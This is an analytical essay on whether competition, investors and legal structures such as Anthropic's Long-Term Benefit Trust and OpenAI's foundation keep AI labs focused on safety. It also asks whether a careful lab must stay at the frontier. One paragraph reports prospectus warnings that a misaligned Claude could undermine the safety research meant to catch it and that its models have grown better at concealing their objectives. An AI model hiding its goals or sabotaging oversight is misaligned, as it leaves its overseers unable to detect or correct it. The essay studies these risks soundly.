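The result of any single experiment may depend on its design. To find out how much, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects morality, and tested the designs on 18,123 people. On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by 0.09 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a random person from the group without competition would behave better than a random person from the competing group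 about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The true effect varied between designs by about twice the average, so competition probably improves behavior in a sizable minority of settings. Competition itself seems to do little harm to ethics, and details such as how replaceable each competitor is matter more.

Ethical competitors may still earn less for acting on their principles. Biggeri, Colucci and colleagues (2017), in *Good deeds, business, and social responsibility in a market experiment*, paired students as rival sellers who each chose a price and a quality, while an algorithm played the buyers. Higher quality cost the seller more and, in the main version, generated a larger donation to a charity of the seller's choice. Development students, who were more inclined to give to good causes, chose an average quality of 220 and earned 23.1 per round,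 while business students chose 194 and earned 28.4. The two groups behaved much alike in a version without donations, so the difference probably came from concern for the charities.

The development students' sacrifice did little to increase donations, because the business students were better at winning customers. The development students' donations averaged 160 and the business students' 151, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Biggeri and colleagues instead compared people by membership in a social organization, pairs of members did raise more for charity than pairs of non-members.

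The consumer-minded firm in the quantity-setting model profited because its rival produced less. The students had no way to commit themselves, and a rival gained nothing by leaving them the market. A lab that spends more on safety without changing what its competitors do could likewise earn less and gain little influence.

### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort that began in 1990, planned to finish sequencing human DNA by 2005. Its scientists agreed in 1996 to post new sequence data online within 24 hours, free for anyone to use. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. It intended to sell access to its data and patent some of the genes.

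The public project sped up. Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its funding for sequencing. That autumn, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins et al., 1998) moved the finishing date forward to 2003 and added an interim target of a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999, the project moved the draft forward again, to spring 2000. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence finished in April 2003. The rivalry coincided with a gain of about a year and a half on the draft and two years on the finished sequence. Some of that gain would probably have come anyway, because much faster sequencing machines, which Celera's parent company sold to both sides, reached the market in the same period.

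The public firm in Delbono and Denicolò's patent race does the opposite, holding back because it doesn't care who wins. The genome project cared a great deal, because a win for Celera would have put the sequence behind a paywall. Its mission widened the gap between what winning and losing were worth to it, much as a saviour premium would.

The fear had some basis. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. Celera's control of a gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, which took two years at most. Even so, that control reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. By going faster, the public project shortened the period in which Celera could charge for access.

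Quality suffered at first. The public draft had about 150,000 gaps and lacked about a tenth of the gene-rich part of the genome (International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium, 2004, *Finishing the Euchromatic Sequence of the Human Genome*). Celera took shortcuts too, reading the genome about five times instead of the roughly ten it had planned and adding the public project's data. Leaders of the public project argued that Celera's draft depended heavily on that data, but Celera's scientists disputed this.

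The public project then spent three more years repairing the sequence, and by 2004 only 341 gaps remained. Celera turned to developing drugs. The public project's mission gave it a reason to keep improving the sequence after the race, when there was little money in doing so.

For AI labs, the case shows that a sincere public mission can make a competitor race harder, and that this can be good for the public when the main danger is a rival's monopoly. It is much less reassuring about safety, because a gap in a DNA sequence harms nobody before it is fixed, whereas a lab that releases a dangerous system may not get the chance to correct its mistake. The public project also gave away its results, which limited what Celera could own. A lab that published its most advanced methods would weaken a rival's monopoly in the same way, but it would also help careless developers catch up.

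### Nonprofit hospitals

American hospitals offer a longer record of nonprofit, for-profit and government providers competing for the same patients. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) studied a change in California's funding in the early 1990s that gave hospitals extra money for treating many poor patients. If nonprofits cared more about helping the poor than about money, they should have responded differently from for-profits.

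Nonprofit and for-profit private hospitals both attracted more of the poor patients whose care had become profitable, many of them from government hospitals, and left the uninsured to government hospitals. The nonprofits mostly saved the extra revenue as financial assets instead of spending it on care for the poor. Government hospitals hardly responded to the incentive, because local governments took back much of the money by cutting their own contributions.

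In a later paper, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan (2002) found that nonprofits with many for-profit competitors nearby responded more strongly to the money than those with few. For-profit chains choose where to operate, so the areas might have differed in other ways, but the differences Duggan could measure didn't explain the result.

Other studies found that ownership makes some difference. *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (Silverman and Skinner, 2004) examined how often hospitals billed the government for the most expensive type of pneumonia and other lung infections, a sign that they were exaggerating how ill their patients were. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of such bills rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofits, 23 at for-profits and 37 at hospitals that converted from nonprofit to for-profit. Nonprofits billed this way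 more often where for-profits had a larger share of the market.

*Making Profits and Providing Care* (Horwitz, 2005) compared the services offered by for-profit, nonprofit and government hospitals. For-profits were the most likely to offer profitable services such as heart surgery, government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones such as psychiatric emergency care, and nonprofits were in between.

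A mission thus seems to survive competition in a weakened form, and for-profit rivals weaken it further. The same could happen to a safety-motivated lab, since nearly all its competitors want profit. But many nonprofit hospitals have that status for historical or tax reasons, and their managers may never have cared about the poor as much as an AI lab's founders care about preventing catastrophe. Hospitals also aren't racing to win a market by being first, so this evidence is relevant to whether a lab would give up revenue for its principles, but hardly relevant to how fast it would try to build the next model.

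## Do legal structures and investors leave room for the mission?

Unlike nonprofit hospitals, OpenAI and Anthropic have shareholders. Both adopted unusual legal structures to keep investors from turning them into ordinary profit-maximizers. These structures give certain people the right to put the mission ahead of profit. Whether they use it depends partly on how much money, staff and computing power the lab would lose as a result.

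### A duty to balance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit business. Their directors must therefore balance profit against a public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law doesn't specify how much weight each of these should get.

Few people can enforce even that duty to balance. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that only shareholders can sue over the balance, and that courts defer to directors who acted with care and had no conflict of interest. The company's status gives no right to sue to people who might be hurt by an unsafe AI system.

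Public benefit status is more useful to directors who already want to resist investors. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. He says Elon Musk's 2022 offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer.

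### OpenAI's cap and its conversion

OpenAI began with a stricter structure, in which a charity sat at the top and its directors owed their duties to the charity's purposes. Usually, only the directors of such a charity or a state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. Investors bought into companies below the charity and accepted a cap on their profits of up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

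Even a cap of 100 times the investment could affect a race. Suppose a careful strategy has a 50 percent chance of returning 20 times the investment, and a reckless one has a 2 percent chance of returning 1,000 times. Without a cap, the reckless strategy returns 20 times the investment on average, and the careful one returns 10 times. With the cap, the reckless strategy's average return falls to twice the investment, so investors would prefer the careful one. The cap reduced what investors could gain from a gamble on winning everything, but it did not discourage ordinary commercial haste.

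OpenAI argued that donations and capped profits couldn't pay for AGI. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26 percent stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that California's conditions let the foundation appoint and remove every director of the business. The conditions also let the foundation's safety committee demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

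These conditions are stronger than a duty to balance, because they specify who can say no, and OpenAI agreed to them with an official outside the company. But Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

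Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have. She also said it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". That applies even to directors who care only about the charity, because the foundation can do more good if its 26 percent stake is worth more.

### What Anthropic told investors

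Anthropic was never a charity, so the attorneys general did not have the same opportunity to set conditions. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged it to postpone its share offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He had no power to force a delay, and the offering went ahead.

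Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and published the prospectus on October 26. It priced the shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed two days later, with 1.127 billion shares sold (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold all but about 24 million of them, raising about $92 billion before fees.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American companies file before first selling shares to the public, describes the usual duty to balance its mission against other interests. This is weaker than a duty to put the mission first. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic does not fully maximize profits. He also thinks the company plays down in it how much it would give up for safety, in order to look like a normal company.

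The mission's protection comes mainly from who holds which votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Holder | Votes | Right to profits from these shares |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% on most other matters, including the remaining directors | No |
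| Public shareholders | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| Employees | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders and employees can own ordinary shares as well. Anthropic warns buyers of those shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* also mentions a warning that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. These limits on shareholders' power are a risk for investors who want more profit, but they protect the mission as long as the people in control still believe in it.

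Other warnings concern the technology. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, does more and more of the company's safety research, so a misaligned version could undermine the work intended to catch it. Anthropic's models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and the company says this may reduce its ability to measure alignment. Nolan adds that, according to the filing, the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards are "incomplete". Such disclosures help a company defend itself against investors who later lose money, but they don't commit it to slowing down.

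OpenAI's closest public counterpart to these pages is its memorandum with California's attorney general. Aprill points out that the law requires such companies to publish so little that outsiders find it hard to judge how well they govern themselves.

### The Trust and its limits

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep Anthropic's board faithful to the mission. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They choose four of the seven directors. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that under the prospectus they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They therefore influence the company mainly through the directors they choose.

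*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, reports that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty on October 7, shortly before the offering. That left the Trust without a majority, since it had chosen three directors and shareholders had chosen three. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. Even a full board might not get to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board.

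Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. According to its lawyers, the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders, who might sue trustees for costing them money, would be very unlikely to sue them for letting the company do something profitable and unsafe.

The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz. He describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its chair runs a global health charity, and the other trustees are the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None made a career in AI safety, though they may all be conscientious.

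The founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes even if they give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares. They lose this control only after their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Investors would therefore gain influence if the founders disagreed over the mission.

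### How a company drifts

These protections address what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called "amoral drift" in their 2017 paper *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. In amoral drift, a public company gradually abandons its social commitments, even though many of its shareholders share them.

Suppose a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and run it irresponsibly for more profit. One small shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling, but would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. But if her shares have a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, the harm counts for only $5 in her decision, and she sells. Like the groups in the mouse experiment, shareholders can together cause a result that most of them would have rejected alone. Directors who foresee such a bid may drop the company's commitments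 first to keep their jobs.

Hart and Zingales suggested writing the commitments into the company's charter, giving some shares more votes than others, or handing control to a board like a charitable foundation's. All three take power away from ordinary shareholders. Anthropic has adopted versions of all three, and OpenAI put a charity in control from the start.

*Amoral Drift* argues that the labs guarded their missions against investors with votes, when the greater danger in a private AI company comes from "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers whom the lab can't do without and who own a share of its future profits.

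A young company can't pay top researchers or a cloud provider entirely in cash, so it pays them partly in shares. The shares give both a reason to favor a risky strategy that might pay off enormously, whereas an employee on a plain salary would prefer a stable employer and a supplier with an unpaid bill would prefer a cautious customer. Both also have influence beyond their votes, because researchers can leave and a cloud provider can cut off the company's access to computers.

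### The November 2023 crisis

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to do so. No shareholder could vote them out, and they had no duty to make money.

Large numbers of employees then threatened to resign. Microsoft, which supplied both capital and computing power, promised them all jobs. Investors who had planned to buy shares from employees started to pull out, and some considered valuing their stakes at zero. Altman returned four days after he was fired, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An employee share sale completed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

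A board's veto is much less useful if the project can move elsewhere. If nine-tenths of the staff would rebuild the lab inside Microsoft, a board that stood firm would keep control of the remaining tenth and lose all influence over the rest. Even directors who cared only about safety might give in, unless they thought the delay from rebuilding was worth more than their influence.

The case is less clearly a contest between safety and profit. An independent review found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. Employees may have wanted to protect their shares, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or thought him the best person to carry out the mission. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that committed staff will resist an outsider who changes their organization's course, whether or not they own shares. *Amoral Drift* describes its own account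 of the board's miscalculation as speculation.

A 2026 Harvard Law paper described by Fortune (2026) is harsher about the directors, arguing that they harmed safety when they fired Altman to protect it. Altman is still in charge, while the directors who cared about safety and leading researchers who shared their concern are gone. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, so the firing may not explain all of their departures.

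*Amoral Drift* considers paying staff in ways that don't reward recklessness. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety goals, but somebody would have to measure safety, and shares that vest after three years give employees little reason to prevent a danger ten years away. The lab could also borrow from sympathetic lenders and pay staff in cash. One proposed bond needs no repayment if the company achieves its social goals, and another turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. Few investors would buy enough of either to fund an AI lab.

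### Can the mission hold?

The best argument that Anthropic won't drift from its mission is that its founders now have control that OpenAI's charity lacked. At OpenAI, staff who sided with the chief executive outnumbered the directors. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the other founders hold the decisive votes, many early employees came for the mission, and Amazon and Google have no votes. A lab with two such backers may also withstand a threat from either one more easily.

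Similar structures have lasted elsewhere, including in Denmark, where charitable foundations control many companies. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that studies generally find such firms about as profitable as ordinary ones, often with less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on their social performance, but it suggests they do at least as well. But these firms seldom have to outspend rivals to survive, and *Amoral Drift* cites research suggesting they do best when the foundation's directors feel like owners, which is harder for trustees on one-year terms.

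Votes also don't stop staff from caring about the share price. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading, but by November 28 its value had dropped closer to $1 trillion, according to Nolan. Employees with shares lost money as the price dropped, and the founders would need those employees' support to overrule the Trust. A staff revolt like OpenAI's would therefore have a legal route at Anthropic if the founders joined it. Employees who feared that the trustees were becoming careless could use the same route.

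Hart and Zingales argue that shareholders don't necessarily stand in the way of a company's mission. Shareholders also breathe the air and care about their neighbors, so a company serves them badly if it does damage that they would pay more to avoid than it earns by causing it. This matters most when the damage is expensive or impossible to repair. Shareholders in an ordinary business can donate their profits to a good cause, but no donation could undo an AI catastrophe.

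This reply conflicts with the founders' control, because Anthropic's voting rules shut out shareholders who want more caution as firmly as those who want more profit. Even if the comptroller's concerns had persuaded every public shareholder, those shareholders would have had only 49.9 percent of the votes. The mission now depends much more on the founders' judgment than on investors' consciences.

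Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of them, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledges reduce the founders' personal reason to chase profit, but a higher share price also means more money for the causes they support. It also means more for Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, whose 5 percent of the company was worth about $70 billion at the offering price. A founder who expects to spend the money well could see commercial success and the mission as nearly the same thing until the two conflict. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

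### Is the weight on the mission fixed?

A race model can reasonably treat the weight a lab gives its mission as constant for a while, because control rights prevent existing investors from taking their money back or outvoting the founders. The assumption becomes less reasonable when the lab needs more money, because it then has to satisfy new investors.

Let V be what the lab would be worth if it only maximized profit, s the value it gives up for the mission, K the new money it needs, and f the largest share of the company it can offer for that money. Investors will pay only if their share is worth at least what they put in:

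f × (V − s) ≥ K, so s can be at most V − K/f.

Suppose a lab would be worth $1,000 billion if it maximized profit, and it can sell investors a 40 percent stake. If it needs $100 billion, it can give up as much as $750 billion of value for the mission. If it needs $200 billion, the limit falls to $500 billion, and at $400 billion it can give up nothing. As the lab needs more capital, its directors will act more like profit-maximizers, even if they care about the mission as much as ever.

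Investors with social aims would relax the limit. If they valued each dollar given up for the mission at 20 cents, the lab could give up $625 billion instead of $500 billion. A lab that needed the full $400 billion still couldn't give up anything, because it would only just repay them even if it pursued profit alone.

Anthropic seems to have room for its mission for now. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, which added about $92 billion, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. But it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so it will need almost $580 billion more from customers, lenders or investors. The founders can keep their freedom if customers pay for most of this, but if growth disappoints, they will need money from investors at the time when investors are least willing to fund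 restraint.

Raising more capital can leave a lab more room for its mission. In the example, each extra dollar does so if it adds over $2.50 to the lab's value. A lab developing a new product without rivals might manage that. In a race, much of the extra spending only offsets what rivals spend, so racing raises K and lowers V, as in Doraszelski's example. A lab that speeds up for the sake of its mission can therefore reduce how much every lab, including itself, can give up for safety.

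## Must a safety-motivated lab stay at the frontier?

Competing at the frontier costs a lab hundreds of billions of dollars and can make its mission harder to pursue. Anthropic's leaders think a careful lab would have far less influence if it weren't at the frontier. Dario Amodei repeated this argument on October 21, 2026, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

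### The argument

Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". He wrote that Anthropic can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply in which Amodei added that this is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. Anthropic had earlier said more bluntly that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin's list included that comment, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

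The full argument for staying at the frontier depends on four claims: advanced AI is coming whether or not the careful lab builds it, useful safety research needs the most capable models, safety standards spread from leading companies to the others, and governments listen to leading companies. If all four are true, a lab that leaves the frontier gives up its influence without preventing advanced AI from being built.

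Most of these claims don't require the lab to be first. A lab three months behind the leader could still study powerful models, publish its safety methods and advise governments. It has to be first only if it wants to keep a careless rival from winning, which is the motive behind the saviour premium.

### The break-even point

Suppose a rival developing advanced AI alone would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab joins the race. It would carry a 10 percent risk if it won, and it has an even chance of winning. If the rival behaved as before, the total risk would fall to 15 percent. But a rival with competition has a reason to cut corners. With p for the careful lab's chance of winning and R for the rival's risk under competition, the total is

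p × 10% + (1 − p) × R.

If the two labs are equally likely to win, this risk is below 20 percent only if R is below 30 percent. If the careful lab wins one time in four, R has to be below about 23 percent. In general, to keep the risk below 20 percent, competition must raise the rival's risk by less than the careful lab's odds of winning times the difference in safety between the two. That limit is ten points at even odds and about 3.3 points at odds of one to three.

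| Careful lab's chance of winning | Highest R if the lab keeps its own risk at 10% | Highest R if the lab's own risk rises to 15% | Highest R if AI also arrives a year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 26.0% |
| 75% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 42.0% |

The third column assumes that competition makes the careful lab less careful too. The last column returns the careful lab's risk to 10 percent, but assumes that its entry brings AI forward by a year and that a year of preparation would have lowered the risk by two percentage points whoever won. Under those assumptions, a lab with a one-in-ten chance of winning could help only by making its rival safer than the rival would have been alone.

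The cost of earlier arrival can outweigh everything else. In Doraszelski's patent race, one firm working alone takes about nine years on average, and two firms take three. At two points a year, those six years would cost 12 points, more than the ten points the careful lab would save if it were certain to win. A third firm shortens the wait by only 14 months or so, which would cost a little over two points. Joining a crowded race therefore does less damage, though the entrant is also less likely to win. (People who badly want the new medicines that AI might bring would count some of the earlier arrival as a gain.)

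The calculation also assumes that only the first successful lab's system could cause a catastrophe. If the careful lab won and the rival still built its own system, with its 20 percent risk, the chance of a catastrophe from one system or the other would be 28 percent.

If the race to the top works, the careful lab doesn't need to win. Suppose its example lowers the rival's risk from 20 to 16 percent. Total risk then falls by four points even if the careful lab has no chance of coming first. But a lab that hopes to help by example rather than by winning should give away its safety methods and accept staying close behind the leader.

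In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic even though he wasn't sure that it did more good than harm. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison can mislead unless one also imagines what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

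### Would someone else do it?

Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he does not think its benefits currently justify that risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it otherwise. The strength of this justification depends on how fully others would replace a lab that left.

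Suppose a careful lab is in a race where competition has pushed its rival's risk to 40 percent. The careful lab has a 10 percent risk and an even chance of winning, so the total risk is 25 percent. If it leaves and nobody replaces it, the rival's risk falls back to 20 percent, which is better than if it had stayed. If a lab as careless as the rival replaces it, the total rises to 40 percent, which is worse. The careful lab should therefore stay if it thinks the chance of being replaced is above 25 percent. If a race between two labs also brings AI forward by the year in the table, that threshold rises to about 32 percent.

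Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that if everyone who considers AI extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies, he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He thinks other developers would almost fully replace them, taking most of the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to progress more slowly, but he thinks their staying away would do more harm than good. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and he told Wiblin that he is not a neutral party.

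Recent events suggest that others can replace a leading lab's work, but with a delay. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That is a gap of about eight months in one skill. If Anthropic had never built Mythos, the world might have had up to eight more months to prepare. It would have had longer if GLM's developers learned from Anthropic's work, and less if another American lab was close behind. Under the table's assumption, eight months would be worth 1.3 points of risk.

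Some of the people who say that AI is coming anyway have also helped to make that true. Carlsmith says that Anthropic's researchers have helped to accelerate AI, citing Amodei's work on OpenAI's early GPT models. Even if others would now quickly replace a safety-motivated lab that left the frontier, such labs may have helped to create the industry that would replace them.

### Do the rivals want to slow down?

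A common view of the AI race is that everyone would like to go slowly, but anyone who did so alone would lose out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would sign a binding agreement to hold back.

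Karnofsky rejects this picture because he thinks too many developers don't believe in the dangers or don't mind them. Such a developer might value a race at 3.5 instead of 2, and would then refuse the agreement. He expects that these rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to be at the frontier. Carlsmith similarly argues that a lab can't justify stopping by asking what would happen if everyone like it stopped, since some competitors would continue regardless and so aren't like it in the relevant way.

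This part of the argument was easier to defend in 2025. Since then Hassabis, Altman and Musk have all expressed some support for a general slowdown. Such remarks are easy to make, and they don't bind DeepSeek or Meta. But they are some evidence that several of the leading developers are in a situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Karnofsky thought.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab is the "someone else" its rivals are worried about. If OpenAI hurries because Anthropic would otherwise overtake it, and Anthropic hurries for the same reason, each is right about the other, but neither would need to hurry if both agreed to slow down. The groups in the mouse experiment faced much the same problem.

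Carlsmith concludes that Anthropic should be ready to support a coordinated halt until researchers understand superintelligence far better. He also thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or publishing safety research. He wishes he were more confident that it would drop out, given the commercial pressure to continue.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

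Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they give two reasons to think a safety-motivated lab must stay at the frontier. Results of safety research on weaker models may not hold for stronger ones, and strong models can do some of that research themselves. On the second point, Karnofsky thinks that even a few months with AI of roughly human ability could yield millions of person-years of safety work before superintelligence arrives.

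A lab can use those months only if its rivals don't force it to move on. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behavior that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then spend its lead on safety research before going further. But CA23 expects that lead to last less than a month. If so, being at the frontier would give Anthropic the right models to study but very little time to do it, unless its rivals agreed to wait.

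The claim would also be false if outsiders could do the research just as well. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes moving to the independent evaluator METR. He doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see the frontier. Evaluators like METR need access to the best models but don't need to own or sell them. However, companies can refuse them access or limit what they do with it. A safety-motivated lab can give its own researchers access when no other lab would, so the claim is strongest where the law does not require companies to give outsiders access.

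Frontier models might also be the wrong thing to study, if some later design is the one that becomes dangerous. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an older online commentary, includes the reply that in this case a frontier lab also does less harm by speeding up the race, since faster progress on today's models wouldn't bring the dangerous ones much closer. That reply is only partly convincing, because the money, chips and engineers that the race attracted would still be available for the next design.

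### Do standards spread from leaders?

Karnofsky describes two ways a frontier lab could make its competitors safer. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for them to adopt, or it can win recruits and customers by being responsible, so that competitors have to become more responsible to keep up. The first way works only for measures that cost a company little. Karnofsky accepts this limit and says the aim is to make the situation better, not to make it good. He sees no way to get the risk really low without government policy.

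His model is the campaign against keeping hens in cages. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and once a few companies had agreed, many others quickly followed. He estimates that about half of the pledges have been kept, perhaps more. But the campaigners didn't own egg farms. They worked out a standard that companies could afford and pressured them from outside to adopt it, so the example supports setting affordable standards more than joining the industry. Unlike the campaigners, though, a frontier lab can show that a safety measure works in a product that sells.

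It is hard to tell whether other labs adopted safety standards from Anthropic or developed them separately. *Two Anthropics*, a skeptical commentary, points out that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks share features with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. The resemblance may come from similar regulatory pressure on all three companies. The commentary also suggests that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. But competition could also have the opposite effect, since a rival that keeps losing customers to a careful lab has more reason to imitate it. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but believes it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

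A leader can also pull standards down. If it drops a commitment that proves too expensive, its competitors have less reason to adopt one.

### Do governments listen to leaders?

*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an outside summary of Anthropic's strategy, describes this motive as keeping "a seat at the table" when governments make AI policy. CA23 also says commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

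In October 2026, the press obtained a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see its proposals as a bill and that it had shared the draft with a few congressional offices (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Few advocacy groups receive such requests, so the episode supports the claim that being at the frontier gives a lab access to policymakers.

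The argument also depends on the lab using its access to reduce risk. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Calvin objected that the draft seemed to make it enormously hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Cimino had already said that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wants, partly because the company was still working out whether and how to turn newer ideas, such as Amodei's on pacing, into policy language. If lawmakers take a draft as the most a safety-minded company would ask for, they could still pass weaker rules than they might have without the company's advice.

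Someone can be heard on AI without running a frontier lab. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who runs a nonprofit, briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI, as Altman and Amodei did. But Bengio is a pioneer of AI, and few critics of AI companies could expect the same invitation.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and reject what they see as a reckless attempt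 to gain power for the greater good. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the nonprofit also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

A defender can reply that a lab can consistently warn about a technology and build it, if others would build it anyway and less carefully. The signatories also accept that Anthropic's rivals are racing, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as an AI safety company and benefits from that reputation. Their complaint is serious if the reputation brings people and money into the race that would otherwise have stayed out.

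The two sides may disagree less about Anthropic's safety than they seem to. In the break-even example, the careful lab's entry can lower the total risk even though that lab has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic could likewise be safer than its competitors without being safe. Carlsmith would accept most of this, since he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Customers and governments would still be making a dangerous mistake if they took "safest lab" to mean "safe lab".

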